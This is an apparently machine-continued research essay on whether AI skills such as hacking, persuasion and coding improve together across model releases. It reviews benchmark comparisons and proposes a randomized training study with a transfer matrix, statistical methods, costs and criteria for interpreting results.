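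The fall may reflect a change in settings more than a loss of ability. Mowshowitz understood that Opus 4.6 had reached its high score with a very large budget for written reasoning, which Opus 4.7 does not support. Opus 4.7 instead adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically. If this difference explains the fall, Opus 4.7 might retrieve information as well as Opus 4.6 with equally long reasoning. Customers who can't change the setting get worse retrieval whatever the cause. But the cause matters for the lineage claim, because a limit on reasoning length is not evidence that training one skill damaged another.

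Later system cards do not show whether the skill recovered, because they list different tests, though these may be better ones. For Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Anthropic lists GraphWalks, a different long-context test in which the model follows links through a long list of connected points. For Opus 5, it lists a programming benchmark instead.

Refusals also complicate some comparisons. Lech Mazur, who runs independent benchmarks, found that Opus 4.7 refused more than half of a set of word puzzles. Counting those refusals as failures would make the model appear to have lost the skill. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9%, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6, though the two models may not have answered equally hard puzzles. The score also fell on the theme test in the table, where refusals played no part.

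Mazur's tests also cover persuasion, which companies measure much less often than coding. Opus 4.7 ranked first on the persuasion benchmark and scored higher than Opus 4.6, but the two did about equally well in a bargaining game. Hacking skill also stayed about the same between the two releases, and retrieval got worse.

Opus 5 shows a smaller decline. Anthropic tests its models on a set of AI research tasks, five of which have scores for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Opus 5 did better on four, including speeding up a piece of code and writing a compiler. On the fifth, forecasting a series of numbers, the error rose from 4.78 with Opus 4.7 to 5.68 with Opus 5. The Mythos line also shows a decline. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never completed it and got through fewer steps on average, although Anthropic's *System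 Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that it equalled or beat Mythos Preview across the company's own hacking tests. Chance could explain either decline, since each involves one task and a few attempts.

### What else changes between releases

Size is probably the most important thing that outsiders can't see. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Mythos 5's number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, up from $5 for Opus 4.7. Larger models cost more to run, so Mythos 5 may well be larger, but a company can also charge more for a model because it is better.

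If the Mythos models are much larger than the Opus models, comparing the two mixes the effect of size with the effects of any changes in training. Anthropic's remarks about security training are unusually informative for a commercial developer, but they are only a sentence or two per model and don't quantify the training.

Test conditions also change. Epoch AI lists a CyScenarioBench score of 36.7% for Mythos 5, taken from Anthropic's launch announcement. The Opus 5 system card, published six weeks later, lists 47.0% for the same model because Anthropic had switched to a subset of nine challenges. The roughly 10-point difference is larger than the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on that subset. Combining scores from the two documents could therefore suggest false progress or hide real progress.

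Opus 4.7 also tokenizes text differently from Opus 4.6 and can use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so the same token limit allows the two models different amounts of work. In another benchmark, ExploitGym, the model under test judges whether each exploit uses the intended flaw, so the judge changes from one release to the next.

Sometimes test conditions make little difference to the score. In the notes to its announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 29.0% on a set of scientific computing tasks in its own test and 30.0% on the public leaderboard. The standard error was 3.5 to 5 points per model, so even a careful repeat of this test could not detect a small decline between releases.

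Developers also retire tests, usually for good reasons. Anthropic dropped two hacking benchmarks during this period because the best models had come close to the maximum score. Such a test can no longer show whether a skill is still improving, but dropping it ends a record that might have covered the whole lineage. The replacements are harder and newer, so the early models often have no scores on them.

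The model a customer can use is not always the one the developer measured. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added filters that detect requests about hacking and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. In June 2026, an outside tester with access only to the public models would have concluded that Anthropic's new release was better at almost everything except hacking.

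## What a decisive study of one model family would look like

A company's releases can differ in size, data, training methods and tests at once, so even a complete set of scores would not show which change improved which skill. A decisive study would copy one model many times and randomly assign the skills each copy practises, so that training would be the only systematic difference between the copies. The single-skill experiments on small models make a similar comparison, but each covers only a few subjects, and none tests hacking or persuasion.

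### Copies with randomly assigned training

The researchers would first pick a checkpoint from late in pretraining, along with the full training state, which is the model's parameters and everything else needed to continue the run as if it had never stopped. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of an experimental type of language model, includes 386 such states from which anyone can resume training.

Next, the researchers would choose the skills and settle on the tests. The skills might be mathematics, coding, hacking, law, translation, planning, bargaining and persuasion. For each skill, the researchers would prepare a block of data that takes up 5% of a copy's training text. Each copy would get either the block or the same amount of ordinary web text. They would assign the blocks at random, but each block would go to exactly half the copies, and copies with one block would be no more likely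 than the rest to have any other. The effect of coding data on persuasion would be the average persuasion score of the copies with the coding block minus the average of those without it.

In the proposed study, each block replaces only web text, so every effect has the same baseline. This avoids the problem with Olmo 3's unbalanced mixes, where adding one kind of data meant removing another. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) describes this tradeoff as a general constraint on data mixes, whose shares must add up to 100%. Developers already run simpler tests of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small training runs in which half the data came from an established mix and half from the new source under test.

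In the closest existing study, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three random seeds. (A seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data.) Some recipes left out code, both code and mathematics, or Reddit discussions. But the models had at most 1 billion parameters, and all ten tests were multiple-choice question answering.

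In their repeated runs, the largest models' scores on most tasks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise, a comparison needs about 16 copies on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each of the eight blocks in its own group, plus a control group, would take 144 copies. The random design needs only 32, because every copy contributes to the estimates of all eight effects.

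Those estimates are averages over many mixes, and a block may work better in some mixes than in others. Mao and Du reanalysed 512 tiny models trained on different mixes of 17 data sources, using the formula

expected loss = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the share of source i, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The second sum runs over pairs of sources. A negative βᵢⱼ means that two sources work better together than their separate effects suggest. Several sources that looked weak on their own became useful in combination with web text. Coding data might likewise help persuasion only in a mix that also contains plenty of conversation.

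The study also needs three groups with fixed mixes. One gets all eight blocks, one gets all but hacking, and one gets all but persuasion. The last two test the lineage claim most directly, because their general capability rises while they get no training in the omitted skill.

Dropping a skill's block of training data isn't enough to leave the skill out, because ordinary web text also contains security advice, sermons and advertisements. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. It filtered individual tokens because models can learn from short medical passages, and deleting every document that contains one would remove a lot of harmless text. Persuasive writing would be even harder to separate from other text. The starting model has also been trained on plenty of it,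 so the study can only measure improvement over that model.

Finally, the researchers would test each copy at several points during training. Ren and colleagues found that some skills fell early in training and recovered later, so testing only at the end could miss part of the effect, and testing only early could show the wrong direction.

### The transfer matrix

The results fit into a square table, the transfer matrix, with a row for each trained skill and a column for each tested skill. The entry for skills j and k is the change in k caused by training that raises j by one unit:

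T(j,k) = (effect of j's training on k) / (effect of j's training on j)

If the coding block raises coding by 10 points and hacking by 4, the entry for coding and hacking is 0.4. The diagonal entries are always 1. An entry means little if the training barely improved the skill it targeted, because dividing by a number near zero can make a small side effect look large.

In the deep world, training can only raise one general ability. If a unit of that ability raises skill j by aⱼ points and skill k by aₖ points, then T(j,k) = aₖ/aⱼ. All the entries are positive, and if the tests have comparable scales, they are all close to 1. In the contingent world, every entry off the diagonal is zero. A few separate clusters of skills would produce blocks of positive numbers, as in this invented example:

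| Trained skill | Coding | Hacking | Persuasion | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bargaining | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

With this matrix, a developer who works only on coding should expect better hacking but no change in persuasion.

The size of an entry depends on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Ten points in coding and ten points in persuasion need not be equal improvements, so an entry of 0.4 does not mean that one skill improved 40% as much as the other. Multiplying an entry by its mirror image, T(j,k) × T(k,j), partly solves this because the units cancel. The product is 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent world. It still doesn't correct for points becoming harder to gain near the top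 of a test.

The gains that Yang and colleagues measured after training one small Qwen model on four subjects are enough to fill in a real transfer matrix:

| Trained subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Science | 0.76 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Logic | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1 |

Every entry is positive, which fits the deep world better than the contingent one. But the highest product of mirrored entries is only 0.27, for mathematics and science, and for logic and puzzles it is 0.02. So most of the improvement from this training was specific to the subject trained. Even this small transfer is probably an overestimate, because the model also learned to present its answers properly, and no control copy was trained on neutral material to measure that effect. However, the matrix describes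 short RL runs, and a longer pretraining run might raise all four subjects together.

### Why a rising series is not enough

Without experimental copies, researchers have only the scores of successive versions. The invented series below shows how misleading these can be.

| Version | Skill X | Gain in X | Skill Y | Gain in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 26 | 8 |
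| 4 | 38 | 8 | 38 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 12 |

The two skills' scores correlate at 0.99, but their gains from one version to the next correlate at exactly zero. A version that improved unusually fast in X was no more likely to improve unusually fast in Y. The scores correlate strongly because both rise over time. Almost any two rising series would correlate strongly, even unrelated ones such as a child's height and the price of bread.

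Taking the changes from one version to the next, known as first differences, removes steady trends, but steady trends in two skills can have a common cause. In the example, every gain is 10 points plus or minus 2. A general ability that grows by the same amount with each version could produce the 10 points in both skills, and the zero correlation describes only the 2-point deviations from that average. Four pairs of gains are also far too few to estimate the correlation, since the 95% confidence interval around zero runs from about −0.96 to 0.96.

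A strong correlation between gains would not settle the matter either, because the developer might have worked hard on both skills for some versions and on neither for others.

### Methods for one subject measured many times

Psychologists have methods for finding the dimensions along which a single person varies. The oldest is Raymond Cattell's P-technique, which applies ordinary factor analysis to a table whose rows are occasions instead of people. For a language model, each row would be a checkpoint.

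Strohacker, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise*, used both kinds of table. They asked 572 people 12 questions, once each, about how ready they felt to exercise, and found four factors, including fatigue and vitality. They then asked another 29 people the same questions 42 to 56 times each. Only two of the 29 had four factors in their own answers, and most had two or three.

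P-technique looks only at scores from the same occasion, as Molenaar (1985), in *A Dynamic Factor Model for the Analysis of Multivariate Time Series*, pointed out. If better reasoning improves coding at once and hacking a few checkpoints later, P-technique could miss part of the connection. Molenaar's dynamic factor model allows for such delays:

z(t) = Λ₀η(t) + Λ₁η(t − 1) + … + Λₛη(t − s) + ε(t)

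Here z(t) is the list of test scores at checkpoint t, η(t) is the hidden factor at that checkpoint, and ε(t) is the part of each score that the factor does not explain. Each Λ contains the tests' loadings on the factor at one delay, up to s checkpoints. The standard version assumes that the scores have no trend, so for a model that keeps improving, researchers would normally analyse the gains or subtract the trend first.

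The simpler method may still be good enough. *The recoverability of P-technique factor analysis* (Molenaar and Nesselroade, 2009) found in simulations that it recovered the underlying processes accurately even when they involved delays. Choosing the number of factors is harder, because the usual rules come from studies of separate people. *Determining the number of factors in P-technique factor analysis* (Lo, Molenaar and Rovine, 2017) tested ten such rules on simulated data in which each observation depended on earlier ones.

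A common rule of thumb for P-technique is 100 occasions. Strohacker and colleagues cite simulations in which 50 gave similar results to 300, though with more random variation. *Relating stability of individual dynamical networks to change in psychopathology* puts the requirement for a related method with six variables at about 90 measurements per person. Some frequency-based methods need more, with Molenaar giving 100 to 300 points as the low end. Five or ten commercial releases are far too few for any of these methods. Olmo 3 7B has more than a thousand pretraining checkpoints, which looks like plenty.

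But neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, because the later one is the earlier one plus a little more training. If one is unusually good at coding for its stage, the next probably will be too. This dependence on earlier values is called autocorrelation. For two unrelated series of n points, each with a correlation of ρ between neighbours, the number of independent points that would estimate their correlation equally well is roughly

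n(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

Repeated measurements of people often have modest autocorrelation. *Time series analysis for psychological research* cites a review of 248 sets of such measurements in which 80% of the autocorrelations were between 0.1 and 0.49. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, 100 measurements give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The autocorrelation between checkpoints a few billion tokens apart could easily reach 0.9, in which case 100 checkpoints would give only about as much information as 10 independent ones.

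Taking first differences reduces this problem but increases noise, because each gain includes the random errors of two scores. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and each score has an independent error with the same standard deviation, two skills with perfectly correlated true gains will have measured gains that correlate at only about 0.33. Wider gaps between checkpoints help, because the true gains get larger and the errors don't.

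The copies also help compensate for short series. *Dynamic Factor Analysis for Multivariate Time Series*, which studies cognitive change in people, tests its method on simulated groups of 10 to 300 subjects, each measured on only 3 to 15 occasions. Researchers could similarly pool ten checkpoints from each of 32 copies. The pooled data would show how skills change together during training, and the random assignment would let researchers identify which training caused the changes.

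### Keeping the tests comparable

The study also depends on measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in every copy and version. Two versions with equal skill should have the same chance of answering each question correctly. If one of them has seen published solutions to a third of a hacking test, its score will rise even if it hasn't improved at hacking.

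*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume this condition holds for models fine-tuned on different data. Training a model on legal questions may raise its MMLU score, but concluding that its general intelligence has increased would be absurd. Random assignment in the proposed study does not remove this problem, because the copies are still trained on different data, which could change what a test measures.

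The usual check looks for questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. But estimating ability requires a test that already works equally well for both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has the same problem with translated benchmarks, so it instead checks whether the questions have the same order of difficulty in every language. Researchers could check the order of difficulty across copies in the same way. If the coding block makes a few hacking questions much easier but leaves the others unchanged, those few may resemble the training data too closely.

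Each test needs questions that the best copy still fails, because scores near the maximum would hide transfer. A copy that rises from 97% to 99% may have improved as much as one that rises from 50% to 75%. Small models are more likely to have the opposite problem, since they may fail every question. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer often predicts later results better than the number of correct answers does, because that probability can rise before the model gets any question right.

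*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models' written transcripts to measure capability when a test has become too easy. In its experiments, transcripts from agentic tasks predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. That is useful for ranking models but risky in a study of transfer. If a measure of hacking mainly reflects general capability, hacking will seem to improve whenever anything else does.

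Prompts and tools must stay the same too, because they can change a score more than training does. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models simple programming problems in deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight symbols. With only the documentation, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), the same model could edit files and run programs, and it solved 98.8% of the same 80 problems. Kimi K2.5 went only from 0% to 5%, so tools can also change the gap between two models.

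Each copy should also take every test several times to measure the randomness in a model's answers. Comparing separately trained copies measures the randomness in training, which can also be estimated with less compute from the last few checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the variation among such checkpoints closely tracks the variation between runs with different seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for seeds that set the initial parameters and 0.86 for seeds that set the data order.

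### Testing a skill that nobody trained

Burnham proposed a test for Epoch AI that uses an unusual skill no developer has trained. Researchers could run this test with open data because they can search the training text for the skill. They could also invent a skill after choosing the starting checkpoint, so that no earlier text could have taught it.

The strange programming languages come close to what Burnham had in mind. Sharma and Chopra found that Python has 340 to more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories, depending on the language, and developers have little commercial reason to train models on these languages. The problems are easy, since top models solve all of them in Python.

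Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents on four of these languages. The agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, although all six scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.71, so agents that did better on SWE-bench Verified also tended to do better on the strange languages. Three Claude models of increasing size scored 24.7%, 66.3% and 86.9% on those languages. These results support broad transfer within programming, but six agents are a small sample, and the study compares finished models.

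The untrained skill also depended partly on a trained one. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code for them. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. A persuasion test might have no such shortcut, so these results are little evidence of whether coding practice would help with persuasion.

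### Cost, and who could run the study

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that training a full-size model on every candidate data mix would be too expensive. Developers therefore train many small models and apply what they learn to large ones. In an example from *LinMix* (2026), training 512 models of 30 million parameters takes about 100 hours in total on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with 2,500 hours for a single 4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens.

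Small models can predict some effects in larger models well. In developing the data mix for Olmo 3, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, trained small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixes. When the small models had at least 15 million parameters, the mixes ranked in nearly the same order as in the large models, with a rank correlation above 0.89, but for 1-million-parameter models the correlation was only 0.73. These rankings used average performance on 52 tasks, though, and a transfer matrix needs a separate measurement for each skill. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), tiny models become unreliable for predicting harder skills such as mathematics and code, and a 15-million-parameter model cannot hack into a network or argue about immigration at all.

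The proposed study would use larger models but avoid most of the cost of pretraining because every copy would start from the same checkpoint. It would need 32 copies with random mixes and 16 for each of the three fixed mixes, or 80 in total. At the rate in *LinMix*, training a 4-billion-parameter copy on 100 billion tokens takes about 2,100 GPU-hours, so all 80 would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $500,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A 32-billion-parameter model would cost about eight times as much. Tests and data would add to the cost, especially for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used about 4,000 people per model, so researchers would probably test persuasion only in the three fixed-mix groups and a sample of the others.

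Open projects could do this now. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for each token. The model's developers released the data mixes and checkpoints from every major stage of training. Researchers have also begun to use earlier model suites to study new questions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracks social bias in ten versions of one model that differ only in their seed, taken from the fifty training runs of *PolyPythias* (2025), and across the 25 recipes of *DataDecide*. Anyone could test the same checkpoints for other skills, though only for skills that such small models have.

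The main limitation in studying dangerous skills is the reliance on open models. The medical filtering study used medicine as a stand-in because its team could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers have such models, their checkpoints, and records of what they were trained on. They could run the study internally and give the copies to outside testers under code names, so the testers would not know which skills each copy had practised.

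### Results that would support or refute the claim

Before training starts, the researchers should decide how large an effect would count. For persuasion, the key comparison is between the copies trained on all eight blocks and those trained on all but the persuasion block. Suppose conversations with the starting model shift people's attitudes by 6 points, and the full mix raises this to 10. If the copies without persuasion data reach 9, three-quarters of the gain came without direct training. If they reach only 6.2, almost none of it did. The comparison is informative only if those copies clearly improved at other skills, since otherwise their general capability did not rise.

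| Result for persuasion | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| It rises substantially without persuasion data, and several unrelated blocks each raise it | Strong support for the causal version of the lineage claim |
| It rises without persuasion data, but only the bargaining and planning blocks raise it | Support for a cluster of related skills, not for one general ability |
| It rises with the full mix but stays flat without persuasion data | Evidence against the causal version; skills rise together only while the developer trains persuasion |
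| It falls without persuasion data while most other skills rise | Evidence against both versions, unless the developer trains persuasion separately |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and a large gain | No conclusion; the study needs more copies or more participants |

The same comparison works for hacking, but if hacking improves only in copies with the coding block, the claim holds for developers who work on coding and not for those who work on law or translation. The hacking test should also score finding flaws separately from finishing exploits, since Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well behind at finishing exploits.

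A flat result after this kind of training would not rule out gains from larger model size. To test for those gains, the researchers would have to pretrain models of several sizes from scratch, with and without the skill's data, and see whether the skill still improves with size when the data are missing. They should also repeat the main study with a second starting model, because skills transferred much less in Llama models than in Qwen models.
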